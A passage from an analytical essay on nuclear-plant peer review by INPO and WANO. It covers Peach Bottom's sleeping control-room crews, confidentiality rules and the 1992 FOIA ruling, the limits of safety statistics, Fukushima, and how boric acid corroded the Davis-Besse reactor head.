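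An NRC spokesman said the sleeping had gone on for at least five months, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that day. If so, it had begun by about the time of INPO's third warning visit, which led to a better rating. INPO's reviewers had correctly described lax supervision and poor attitudes for two years, but they had not learned how bad the night shifts were, presumably because operators stay awake when they know visitors are in the plant.

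The company's investigators later interviewed many of the people who had worked on the shifts. An INPO manager who read the interviews found reports of one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and another when only one person was there while both reactors were running. People also described video games, rubber-band fights, and a worker asleep under a coat on a table in another control room.

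### What changed after the shutdown

In April 1987 Everett asked INPO to form a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. But in August the company sent the NRC its recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. On 28 August Pate briefed a committee of the company's directors at their request. He told them that the plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters.

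Austin travelled to Atlanta on 10 September to dispute this. He said that an outside consultant had examined the company and found that the problems were confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the consultant's president told Pate that the problems originated at headquarters, and that he had told Everett and Austin so weeks earlier. On 14 September the company's managers still presented their version at a public meeting with the NRC's commissioners, who did not accept it.

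INPO evaluated the plant again that month and returned its rating to 5. It found many of the problems it had reported in each of the previous three years. In October, at the exit meeting for a review of headquarters, Everett asked why INPO was telling him all this when the company had just reorganised. In December Austin refused to let INPO see the interviews with the shift workers until Pate insisted.

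Pate then wrote the letter of 11 January 1988, in which he called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that shift superintendents, supervisors, operators and the plant manager had lost their posts or faced other measures, while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He sent copies for every director and asked Everett to forward the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, and the NRC's chairman and two of its senior officials.

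Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January. He wrote that it raised no new substantive issues, but that he, Everett and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility. By then the company was looking outside for someone to lead its nuclear work and had already hired 29 people from elsewhere. Everett and Austin gave up their posts in 1988.

In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988), Stello, the NRC's most senior official, also proposed action against individual shift crew members. The NRC approved a restart in April 1989. Unit 2 stayed shut until May and Unit 3 until December (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*). The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut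 for Napping*).

### Did peer pressure work at Peach Bottom?

For more than two years, INPO did not get the changes it wanted, despite private meetings with Everett, the lowest possible rating, several letters, and an insurer entitled to the reports. The NRC did no better while it limited itself to letters, meetings and a $200,000 penalty. The company changed much more after it lost the use of both reactors, at a cost more than a thousand times that penalty.

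INPO had a larger effect after the plant was shut down. It told the directors that their own managers were giving them a false picture, and that dismissing operators would not fix a problem at headquarters. The NRC had reached a similar view. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists corporate management's failure to find and correct the problem among the reasons for the shutdown order. INPO's contribution was to take three years of evidence to the board and ask why no one senior had been held accountable for the failure.

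Pate's list of recipients also shows who could put pressure on the company. NEIL could raise its insurance premiums, the co-owners could object to paying for an idle plant, and the NRC could keep the plant closed. INPO could do none of these things. Even the co-owners, all INPO members, were to receive the letter from Everett rather than from INPO.

Peach Bottom is therefore evidence that peer review can identify a badly run plant early, but may need a regulator when the plant's owners reject its findings. It is a single case, and it became public because it went wrong. A chief executive who corrected a plant after one embarrassing conversation with INPO would have left no public record, so nobody outside the industry can say how many have done so.

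In the letter, Pate also advised the company to cut back on checks outside the normal chain of command, because they could weaken managers' sense of responsibility. He thought the General Electric engineers had probably made the crews behave worse. But those engineers exposed the crews, and they succeeded only by going around the managers.

### Who may read a report

The following table describes the rules in the early 1990s, when outsiders examined them most closely.

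| Reader | What they could see |
|---|---|
| The plant's operator | The full evaluation and rating |
| Other operators | The ranking, in the chief executives' closed session, and reports of events |
| NEIL | Evaluation reports |
| Liability insurers | No INPO reports |
| NRC | Evaluation reports, by reading the operator's copy, and reports of events |
| The public | No INPO reports |

The NRC had limited access to INPO's evaluations. According to GAO, a policy the NRC adopted in August 1990 required resident inspectors, who work permanently at a plant, to read each evaluation promptly and record that they had done so. They checked whether it broadly agreed with the NRC's own findings and whether the operator had reported every significant safety issue to the NRC. Their supervisors were to read it when they visited the plant. But NRC staff were not to keep an evaluation, copy it for colleagues,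 or use it as the basis for regulatory action.

If an NRC inspector read about a pressing danger in an INPO evaluation, the NRC could ask the operator what it was doing about the problem, as long as the head of the regional office agreed. NRC staff told GAO that this would be rare, because their inspectors normally knew about serious problems already. They could not name a case in which an INPO evaluation had led to follow-up.

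The NRC had tightened these rules after a House subcommittee complained in April 1990 that it had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without first reviewing certain INPO reports on the plant. The NRC replied that it had not needed to read every report, since operators must tell it about serious violations anyway. Four months later it required its inspectors to read them all.

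### The 1992 court ruling

The Critical Mass Energy Project, the nuclear campaign of the consumer group Public Citizen, tried to obtain INPO reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Edwards recounted during the case that INPO had shared the reports with the NRC since 1982 and that the NRC refused the group's request in 1984. The dispute concerned INPO's reports of events, which the NRC did keep, not its evaluations of individual plants.

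The Act lets an agency withhold confidential commercial information. Under a test dating from 1974, information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. On 21 August 1992, all the judges of the D.C. Circuit reconsidered this test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*.

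The court kept the existing test for information that a company has to hand over, but set a simpler one for information supplied voluntarily. An agency may withhold voluntary information if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO had given its reports to the NRC voluntarily and did not publish them, so the NRC could withhold them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 22 March 1993, according to the Department of Justice.

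The distinction matters to anyone designing a similar arrangement because, under the ruling, a regulator could promise more secrecy for reports submitted voluntarily than for reports it demanded. This gave the NRC a reason not to demand them. The gap narrowed in 2019, when the Supreme Court, in a dispute about food-stamp sales, rejected the requirement to show competitive harm.

A more basic protection for INPO's evaluations was that NRC inspectors read them at the plant and left them there, so the NRC had few copies that anyone could request.

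### Public Citizen's comparison

In December 1993 Public Citizen published some of what it had failed to obtain in court. It had acquired INPO evaluations of 56 plants, though it would not say how, and compared them with the NRC's public periodic assessments of the same plants.

Public Citizen concluded that the NRC had missed or contradicted two-thirds of the problems INPO had found. In Illinois the share was 60 per cent, according to *NRC Accused of Ignoring Nuclear Hazard Reports* (2012), a blog's copy of a newspaper story from the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the NRC had addressed 13 of the 35 problems INPO had cited in operator training and qualification. The comparison found gaps in all eight areas that INPO evaluated (Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*).

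These figures overstate how much the NRC did not know. An NRC assessment summarized 12 to 24 months of inspections, while an INPO evaluation listed what one team had found in about two weeks. A fault missing from the NRC's summary could still appear in one of its inspection reports. INPO also looked for ways a plant fell short of excellence, many of which broke no rule.

The NRC's reply to a senator about Davis-Besse, dated April 1994, makes it possible to check one plant in detail. INPO had made five findings there in January 1993. Public Citizen counted three of them as missing from the NRC's assessment and two as contradicted by it. The NRC went back through its inspection reports and found the following:

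- INPO had criticised teamwork among operators in the simulator. NRC inspectors had recorded similar weaknesses but did not consider them important enough for the summary.
- The plant was late in reporting equipment failures to an INPO database, or did not report them at all. The NRC did not require these reports and had not checked them.
- The plant could not be sure how accurate its workers' radiation badges were. The NRC had missed this, and judged the possible error to be small.
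- Many radiation technicians did not know the lessons of overexposures at other plants. The NRC had not looked into this, because its policy was not to follow up INPO's recommendations.
- The plant was passing people in radiation training who had not shown that they could work safely. One trainee scored 95 per cent after removing protective clothing in the wrong order. NRC inspectors had seen poor work in radiation areas but had not traced it to the training.

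By its own account, the NRC had clearly recorded one of the five findings and part of another. It pointed out that INPO had not thought any of the five serious enough for the summary at the front of its report, which mentioned only strengths. That is a fair answer to the charge that the NRC ignored grave dangers. But the NRC's account also means that INPO's team had seen several things that the NRC's inspectors had not, so the evaluation was worth reading.

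The resident inspector had read it, but his supervisor, who should also have read it, had not. The NRC found similar lapses at other plants. Three years after GAO's report, the NRC was still not following its own rule.

The NRC needed INPO's permission to write this reply. In a letter of 4 March 1994, which the NRC also released, an INPO vice president complained that Public Citizen had obtained the evaluations surreptitiously. He allowed the NRC to paraphrase two of them, for Davis-Besse and Millstone, on that occasion only.

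### Candour and its price

INPO officials gave GAO several reasons for keeping its evaluations confidential. An evaluation focuses on where a plant falls short of excellence, so a reader could mistake a good plant for a dangerous one. Staff would speak less openly if newspapers might print what they said. A company facing public criticism would defend itself and concentrate on meeting the legal requirements, and INPO would start to look like a second regulator.

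Companies' reactions to the NRC's public reports give some support for this. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group critical of the industry, writes in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that operators complained that investors used those reports, which affected share prices, borrowing costs and insurance. Operators were also reluctant to talk openly with the NRC for fear of punishment. But their complaint about investors shows that publicity puts strong pressure on operators, which INPO gives up by keeping its findings confidential.

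Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether INPO's reviews are effective. POGO reported that the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee ran for nearly fifteen years with unreliable radiation monitors, despite audits by INPO and the NRC. Without seeing INPO's evaluations, an outsider cannot know whether its reviewers missed the problem or reported it to a company that did nothing, and the two failures would need different remedies.

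People outside the industry have also had to trust a body with divided interests. According to POGO, more than half of INPO's twelve directors in the mid-1990s also sat on the board of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group. Ivan Selin, a former NRC chairman, accused INPO of lobbying after it complained about an NRC manager on behalf of a utility.

The NRC sometimes did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned operators confidentially. It issued about 90 notices a year to warn operators of problems, and over two years it dropped about 12 more for this reason. One of these would have covered wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. Much of the factual information about events was public anyway, but people living near the plants could not learn that the NRC thought a problem might be widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices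 regardless of what INPO had done.

In 1982 the NRC cut back its inspections of plant management from ten plants in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. NRC staff thought INPO's evaluations were more thorough than their own. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. But whenever a regulator does this, the public loses access to inspection results it could otherwise have read.

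The argument that secrecy encourages candour is strongest for what a technician tells a reviewer in an interview. It is weaker for the rating, which INPO could publish without revealing who said what, although staff might then speak less openly to protect the rating. It also does not explain why the NRC should read an evaluation without keeping a copy.

Confidentiality did not make Philadelphia Electric's executives candid. They resisted INPO's conclusions in private meetings and tried to withhold the interviews with the shift crews. The General Electric engineers spoke candidly, first to the utility's managers and then to the NRC, which could shut down the plant.

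## Judging whether peer review made plants safer

Outsiders cannot read INPO's evaluations, but they can see how the plants perform. American reactors now shut down unexpectedly far less often than in 1980, produce more electricity, and expose their workers to less radiation. This record shows that plants became more reliable, and probably safer from day to day. It is much weaker evidence that INPO caused the change, though INPO's supporters often cite it as proof that peer review works. It also provides little information about the risk of a severe accident.

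### Forty years of figures

Most of the long-run figures come from *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by NEI, the industry's lobbying group, which collected the data from INPO and the NRC. Two NRC documents, the *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* and the *Fiscal Year 2015 Results of the Industry Trends Program* (2016), give averages over shorter periods.

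| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams a year, median reactor | 7.3 in 1980 | 0 in 2000 | NEI |
| Automatic scrams a year, average per reactor | 0.64 in 1999 | 0.38 in 2015 | NRC |
| All unplanned scrams, whole industry | 285 in 1988 | 48 in 2019 | NEI |
| Share of capacity available | 62.7% in 1980 | 93.4% in 2018 | NEI |
| Safety system failures per reactor | 0.60 in 2006 | 0.92 in 2015 | NRC |
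| Workers' total radiation dose per reactor | 93 person-rem in 2006 | 68 person-rem in 2015 | NRC |
| Significant events per reactor | 0.03 in 2006 | 0.01 in 2015 | NRC |

Scrams fell fastest before 2000. By then the median number of automatic scrams per reactor was zero a year, meaning at least half of all reactors had none. The average stays above zero as long as a few reactors have scrams, so quoting the median makes the industry look better than quoting the average.

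After that, progress slowed. Including manual scrams, the NRC's scram rate was 0.48 per 7,000 hours of operation (typically about a year's running for one reactor) in 2006 and 0.54 in 2015, with no clear trend. Manual scrams belong in the count because a crew that expects an automatic scram can shut the reactor down by hand first and keep the plant's automatic figure low. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) counted 46 events involving unplanned scrams in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022, which is fewer than one for every two reactors each year.

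The share of capacity available is a poor measure of safety. It rises when equipment breaks down less, which is good for safety too. But it also rises when refuelling takes less time, and NEI reports that the average refuelling outage is now about a third as long as in the 1990s. A plant that postpones an inspection to keep running will score higher until something fails.

Safety system failures, which are faults that stopped a safety system from doing its job or could have, became significantly more frequent between 2006 and 2015. NRC staff explained that the first four years had been the best in 28 years of data, and that failures had then returned to their normal level. That is plausible, since the average for 2001 to 2004 was 0.86, but it also means that this measure had hardly changed in about 15 years.

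NEI nevertheless states that every INPO and NRC indicator improved over the 20 years to 2020. Its own appendix includes an exception. In 2004, 98 per cent of reactors met INPO's goals for keeping three standby safety systems available, which left almost no room for improvement, and in 2018 the figure was 97 per cent.

Radiation doses have fallen over a longer period. INPO puts the total dose at about a seventh of its level in the 1980s. The decline may now have stopped. According to the NRC, the total for five kinds of nuclear licensee, including reactors, was 6,816 person-rem in 2024 (ten workers who each receive 0.1 rem receive one person-rem between them). That was 10 per cent less than in 2023 but 1 per cent more than the average of the previous five years.

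Significant events are so rare that their rate varies widely from year to year. It rose from 0.03 per reactor in 2006 to 0.13 in 2011, then fell to 0.01 in 2015. With about 100 reactors, that is roughly three, thirteen and one events in those years. Someone who started the comparison in 2011 could claim a drop of more than 90 per cent by 2015.

The NRC also grades each reactor's performance, and it put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, up from 85 of 94 the year before, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). When the system began in 2000, about three-quarters were in the top category. But for many of its indicators, the NRC had set a pass mark that about 95 per cent of plants already met in 1997 and 1998. A top grade therefore shows that a plant does about as well as most plants did in the late 1990s, which is below INPO's standard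 of excellence.

### Other reasons plants improved

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) attributes the improvement to changes such as resident inspectors at every site, immediate reporting of serious events, better emergency planning and more attention to human performance. Its list does not include INPO. NEI credits the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO, and a shift in regulation towards the equipment that matters most for safety. All of these organisations have an interest in who gets the credit.

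INPO and many of the new rules date from the same few years after Three Mile Island, so their timing cannot separate their effects in the early 1980s. Later changes are easier to place. Miller (2019), in *Maintaining the Atom*, traces the NRC's Maintenance Rule, which requires plants to monitor how well their maintenance works. The NRC issued it in July 1991, but plants did not have to comply until 1996. NEI's scram figures can be set beside those dates:

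| Year | Unplanned scrams | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 285 | First year of the series |
| 1991 | 201 | NRC issues the Maintenance Rule |
| 1996 | 138 | Rule takes effect |
| 2001 | 90 | Half of the plant sales described below have taken place |
| 2019 | 48 | Last year of the series |

About 60 per cent of the fall had happened by 1996, when enforcement of the rule began, so enforcement cannot have caused all of it. Plants had five years to prepare for the rule and had known since the 1980s that the NRC wanted one, so their preparations may have caused some of the earlier fall. INPO was also pressing plants to improve maintenance during those years, partly so that the NRC would not need to.

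Better equipment explains part of the trend, but it is not really a separate explanation from INPO's work. NEI attributes some of the fall in scrams to INPO's campaign against "single point vulnerabilities", which are single components whose failure can shut down the whole plant. In such cases INPO found the weakness, an engineer designed the replacement, and the utility paid for it. Radiation doses also fell for a mix of reasons. ISOE, an international programme that collects data on workers' exposure, lists regulation, new technology, changes to plants, better water chemistry, management support and the worldwide exchange of experience. Peer review could have helped with several of these.

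The industry's average can also improve because bad plants close. If 90 reactors have two scrams a year each and ten have six, the average is 2.4. If the ten close, the average falls to 2.0, although no reactor has improved. NEI compared its averages with and without the plants that had closed since 2000 and found very little difference. That comparison leaves out the closures of the 1990s, when scrams were falling fastest. Still, closures can explain only a small part of the drop from about 2.6 scrams per reactor in 1988 to about 0.5 in 2019, so most of the plants that stayed open must have improved.

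### Studies of the plant sales

From the late 1990s, many American states let power plants compete on price. Utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent companies, which earned the market price for their electricity instead of a rate set by a state commission. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this by comparing plants that were sold with plants that were not. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. As an invented example, suppose scrams fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold plants and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. The method would attribute only the extra drop of 0.2 to the sale, because whatever caused the other 0.3 affected both groups.

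Hausman found that safety, if anything, improved more at the sold plants. They had fewer unplanned scrams, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are uncommon. In a summary for general readers, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners took more care because a shutdown cost them so much in lost sales. This explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman warned that the result might not hold under weaker regulation or at a plant about to close permanently.

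Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of scrams after correcting what they considered problems in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The evidence is stronger that output rose after the sales. Earlier research had put the rise at 10 percentage points, and Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, found that it held up with more years of data.

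Even if Hausman is right, the sales cannot explain most of the national trend. By 2001, the median year of sale, unplanned scrams had already fallen from 285 to 90. Some owners may have started improving earlier because they expected competition, but the fall was well under way in 1990, before states began to restructure their markets.

These studies also don't show whether INPO works. Every plant in both groups belonged to INPO, so any effect it had on all of them cancels out in the comparison.

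### Why INPO's effect is hard to measure

To measure INPO's effect in the same way, a researcher would need to compare its members with American plants that were not members, but there have never been any.

Foreign plants offer a possible comparison. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that American plants were substantially more reliable than those in other highly developed economies, including countries that had opened their electricity markets earlier and more fully. Something about the United States other than market opening must therefore matter. It could be INPO, the NRC, the size of the American industry or the design of its plants. Benson also measured reliability, which overlaps with safety but is not the same.

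Researchers can measure the effect of other kinds of inspection by comparing plants within the United States. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) noticed that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. They estimated that doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, partly because the scores are already close to 100 per cent. The study was possible because inspectors differed from plant to plant and the NRC's records were available.

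INPO's work also varies between plants. It could not reach every plant at once, either in its first round of evaluations or when it introduced specialist visits. A researcher could check whether plants improved in the year after a visit, compared with plants still waiting for one. A sharper test would check whether, when INPO criticised maintenance at one plant and training at another, maintenance improved more at the first and training more at the second. INPO holds the ratings and reports needed for this, but keeps them confidential.

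None of the studies above isolates INPO's contribution. Claims that INPO transformed the industry usually rest on before-and-after comparisons, some of them loose. Reliabilityweb gives INPO much of the credit for a rise in the share of capacity used, from 48 per cent in 1971 to about 90 per cent in the 2000s, but INPO did not exist for the first eight of those years.

There is still a reasonable case that INPO helped. Its teams found real faults, as at Peach Bottom and in the five findings at Davis-Besse that the NRC later checked. It spread lessons between plants that had failed to share them. The industry improved in the areas INPO worked on. This evidence supports the view that INPO was one of several causes of the improvement, but it is not enough to determine whether INPO accounts for a tenth of it or half. A body that wants better evidence could choose at random which members to review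 first, then compare them with the others before reviewing those.

### Frequent faults and rare accidents

INPO's founders wanted above all to prevent another Three Mile Island. Nobody can measure success at that by counting, so even proof that INPO had halved the number of scrams would not prove that it had achieved its main aim.

Take 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident in any year. Over 20 years they complete 2,000 reactor-years, and 2,000 divided by 10,000 is 0.2. The expected number of accidents is therefore one fifth of an accident, and the most likely outcome by far is none. The same sum for a worse industry and a better one gives the following:

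| Chance of an accident per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20 years | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% |

Twenty years without an accident are evidence that an industry is not like the first, but they barely help to distinguish the second from the third, although the third is ten times safer. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, one would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take 100 reactors 300 years.

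A longer American record is still only weak evidence that plants became safer. Excluding small early prototypes, the country's power reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years when Three Mile Island melted down in 1979, and have run for about 4,500 since without another meltdown. If the risk had never changed and one meltdown was going to happen somewhere in those 5,000 reactor-years, it would have had a one in ten chance of falling in the first 500. The comparison is also biased, since people start counting from 1979 because the accident happened then.

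Engineers try to fill the gap by studying near misses. The NRC calls an event or fault a precursor if it gave the reactor at least about a one in a million chance of core damage. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. The rate neither rose nor fell significantly within that decade. Two losses of outside electricity accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so even this measure depends heavily on a couple of events. One warning sign in the report is that emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the outside supply fails, were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the highest three-year total on record.

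Computer models can also estimate the chance of core damage at each plant. NEI put older and newer failure rates into the NRC's models of six common types of plant and found that the calculated risk had fallen by a factor of about three to seven. At one type, the risk fell from roughly 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 69,000. This is useful evidence because pumps and valves fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured, and the model calculates how several failures could combine. But the estimate covers only the failures included in the model. NEI also notes that these models assume a plant complies fully with the regulations. If a plant has broken a rule without anyone noticing, the calculated risk will be too low.

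The relation between small faults and large accidents is also uncertain. Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer scrams and fires are also less likely to have a disaster. This is reasonable where both have the same cause, such as careless maintenance, but less convincing for floods or for slow damage that nobody inspects. The NRC ran a programme to look for worsening trends across the industry. Its staff reported in about 2001 that they had found none, while the lid at Davis-Besse was corroding, and they reported the same for the years through 2004, after the corrosion was discovered. The programme was working as intended, since it tracked industry averages, which one damaged lid barely affects. The NRC ended it in 2016, and the agency's *Industry Trends* page states that the programme had never led to any regulatory action.

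### Fukushima as a second test

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the site, where the defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres. The water flooded most of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Without working pumps to cool it, the fuel in three reactors overheated and melted.

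TEPCO belonged to WANO, so the accident counts against any claim that peer review prevents disasters. But it is weak statistical evidence. The world's 430 or so reactors ran for about 9,500 reactor-years between WANO's founding in 1989 and the tsunami. At a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect roughly one accident, and there was one, if the three meltdowns count as a single accident with a single cause. The total could easily have been the same whether WANO had reduced the risk a great deal or not at all.

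The cause of the accident is more informative than the count. WANO does not publish its reports on TEPCO, so outsiders know more about the scope of its reviews than about what its teams told the company. The reviews covered how people ran a plant, not whether its design could withstand the worst flood likely at the site. A team could have correctly found that the operators were well trained and the generators were in perfect order without asking whether the generators stood too low.

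TEPCO had reason to ask about its tsunami defences, because in 2008 its staff had calculated that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres. Managers sent the question for further study and did not raise the defences. Another Japanese operator, Tohoku Electric, had taken the danger seriously and built its Onagawa plant on ground almost 15 metres above the sea. Onagawa was closer to the centre of the earthquake than TEPCO's plant but still shut down safely. A review that compared the two sites' flood defences would have revealed the difference. Peer review is well suited to finding such differences, but WANO's reviewers did not examine flood defences.

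Government regulation failed at Fukushima along with voluntary self-regulation. The Japanese government had licensed the plant, and its inspectors did not make TEPCO build higher defences. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* includes the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the themes of inquiries into nuclear accidents.

### What WANO changed afterwards

WANO set up a commission under Tom Mitchell, head of the Canadian operator Ontario Power Generation. The commission recommended that WANO review plants more often, look at more than day-to-day operation, and give each plant an overall assessment. It also recommended reviews of company headquarters and a better system for helping members during an emergency. WANO's members approved the recommendations in October 2011.

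WANO has carried out the change in frequency and now reviews each plant every four years, having previously aimed for at least once every six. Dalton confirmed in February 2026 that this was still the practice. Teams also return halfway through the cycle. More frequent visits give a plant less time to decline unnoticed, but they would have made little difference at Fukushima if every team had looked at the same things.

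The scope of reviews has also widened. Emergency preparedness and fire protection are now among the nine main areas of a full review, so a team should ask how the crew would cool the fuel if all normal power failed. This is probably the most valuable reform, because it does not depend on predicting the cause of an accident. Portable pumps and a practised crew help after a flood, a fire or an earthquake.

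The reform did not extend to plant design, which WANO was still not evaluating in 2018. This is partly because assessing a flood defence takes specialists in earthquakes and coasts, and the visiting shift managers who carry out reviews usually lack that expertise. Regulators also already approve designs, but the regulator had approved Fukushima's. Reviewers could at least ask the operator for any study that suggests the design assumptions are wrong, and ask what managers decided to do about it. An honest answer from TEPCO would have included the calculation from 2008.

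WANO's use of overall grades brings its method closer to INPO's, but like INPO, it keeps the grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether its regional centres grade equally strictly, or whether plants with poor grades improve faster than others.

WANO monitors plants quarterly in addition to visiting them every four years. According to Dalton, members who notice a decline in their figures can ask for help, and WANO uses the data to decide who needs it most. WANO's chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, said that the next task was to keep the system going and get members to use it. The monitoring should help with decline that shows up in maintenance backlogs and equipment failures, but not with a constant weakness such as Fukushima Daiichi's inadequate flood defences.

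## How the Davis-Besse reactor head corroded and what signs it gave

While the industry's average figures were improving, leaking water was corroding the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The damage took years and spread boric acid and rust around the building. Plant staff saw nearly all of this and had an explanation for most of it. They discovered the hole in the lid in March 2002, only because a repair went wrong.

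### The nozzle that tipped over

The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the plant, shut it down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and to check the 69 nozzles in the reactor vessel head for cracks. Such cracks had been turning up at similar plants for more than a year. Ultrasonic tests showed cracks through the walls of nozzles 1, 2 and 3, near the centre of the head. On 5 March a crew began to repair nozzle 3 by cutting away its lower part from the inside. The cutting machine suddenly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tipped and was leaning on its neighbour, according to an NRC inspection report (2002). More than six inches of steel normally hold a nozzle upright, so this should have been impossible.

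Workers pulled out the nozzle, washed away the boric acid deposits around it, and found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches, about the size of a postcard. The head was 6.63 inches thick, and in the cavity all the carbon steel had corroded away, leaving only the stainless steel lining on the inside of the head. The lining was 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick and had bulged upward by about an eighth of an inch. It protects the head from corrosion, and the designers had not counted on it to hold any pressure. The reactor's water pushes outward at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, so the exposed lining had been withstanding roughly 43,000 to 65,000 pounds of force.

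### How a small leak dissolved the steel

The nozzles are tubes of a nickel alloy called Alloy 600, with walls about 0.6 inches thick. The alloy resists ordinary corrosion but can crack under tension in hot water. The tension comes from the weld that fixes each nozzle to the inside of the head. The weld shrinks as it cools, pulling the nozzle wall outward.

The company's investigators, in FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), reconstructed what probably happened at nozzle 3:

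1. A crack started in about 1990, give or take three years, and had grown through the wall by some time between 1994 and 1996.
2. Water seeped through the crack into the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head. At first all of it turned to steam at once, so the gap stayed almost dry and the steel corroded slowly.
3. The crack grew longer and let more water through. Nearly half of this water turned to steam as its pressure dropped. The rest had to draw heat from the surrounding steel before it could boil, which cooled the steel.
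4. In time the steel could no longer supply enough heat to boil off all the water. Liquid collected, and the boric acid in it became more concentrated as some of the water boiled away. Oxygen reached the liquid from the air, and the carbon steel began to dissolve quickly.
5. The acid ran downhill from the nozzle and dissolved a hollow under the crust of deposits. When it reached the stainless steel lining, which it could not easily dissolve, it spread sideways.

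The investigators were fairly sure how this sequence began and ended. Other plants had had leaks that stayed dry, and the finished cavity looked as though concentrated liquid acid had formed it. Their account of how a dry leak led to liquid acid was partly conjecture.

Most leaking nozzles elsewhere had not gone past the second step. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which has reactors from the same manufacturer, each leak left less than one cubic inch of deposits, about the amount left by a gallon of water leaking over two years. The deposits on the Davis-Besse head in 2002 weighed an estimated 900 pounds, about the amount left by 20,000 gallons. American plants had found at least 30 leaking nozzles since November 2000, and none had reported a loss of steel like this one. FENOC's investigators thought Davis-Besse was different because its cracks were longer and had leaked for years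 before anyone noticed.

### If the lining had failed

If the lining had torn, the reactor's water would have burst out through the top of the vessel. This would have wrecked the reactor and contaminated the containment building even if the emergency pumps had kept the fuel covered. If the pumps had failed, the fuel could have melted, as it did at Three Mile Island.

The leak also affected other equipment the plant would have needed in such an accident. The containment air coolers blow air across tubes of cold lake water, and after an accident they help remove heat from the building. Boric acid kept clogging them. The company had decided in 1992 that clogged coolers would still work, but the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* criticised that judgement because it assumed winter conditions and was not based on any tests.

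The NRC's precursor programme later estimated that the plant had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in its last year before the shutdown. This estimate covered both the cavity and faults in the emergency equipment. A meltdown was unlikely, but the risk was 6,000 times the programme's threshold for counting an event as a precursor.

### Twenty months or six years

In tests that imitated a leaking nozzle, boric acid solution dissolved steel at around 4 inches a year. At that rate, it would get through the 6.63-inch head in about 20 months (6.63 ÷ 4 = 1.66 years). Davis-Besse refuelled every two years, so at worst the acid could eat through a sound head between one refuelling outage and the next.

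The real cavity probably grew more slowly for most of its life. FENOC's investigators thought fast corrosion began around 1998 and extended the cavity by about 8 inches in four years, an average of 2 inches a year. If the growth rate rose steadily, it would have reached about 4 inches a year by the end.

The utilities that owned Babcock & Wilcox reactors had expected such damage to develop much more slowly. In 1993, their owners' group assessed the danger of cracked nozzles and predicted that a crack would take at least six years to get through a nozzle, and that the head could then corrode for another six years before it passed the safety limits. The group assumed that a leak would corrode away no more than 1.07 cubic inches of the head's steel a year. At that rate, the cavity beside nozzle 3, which measured about 125 cubic inches, would have taken 117 years to form.

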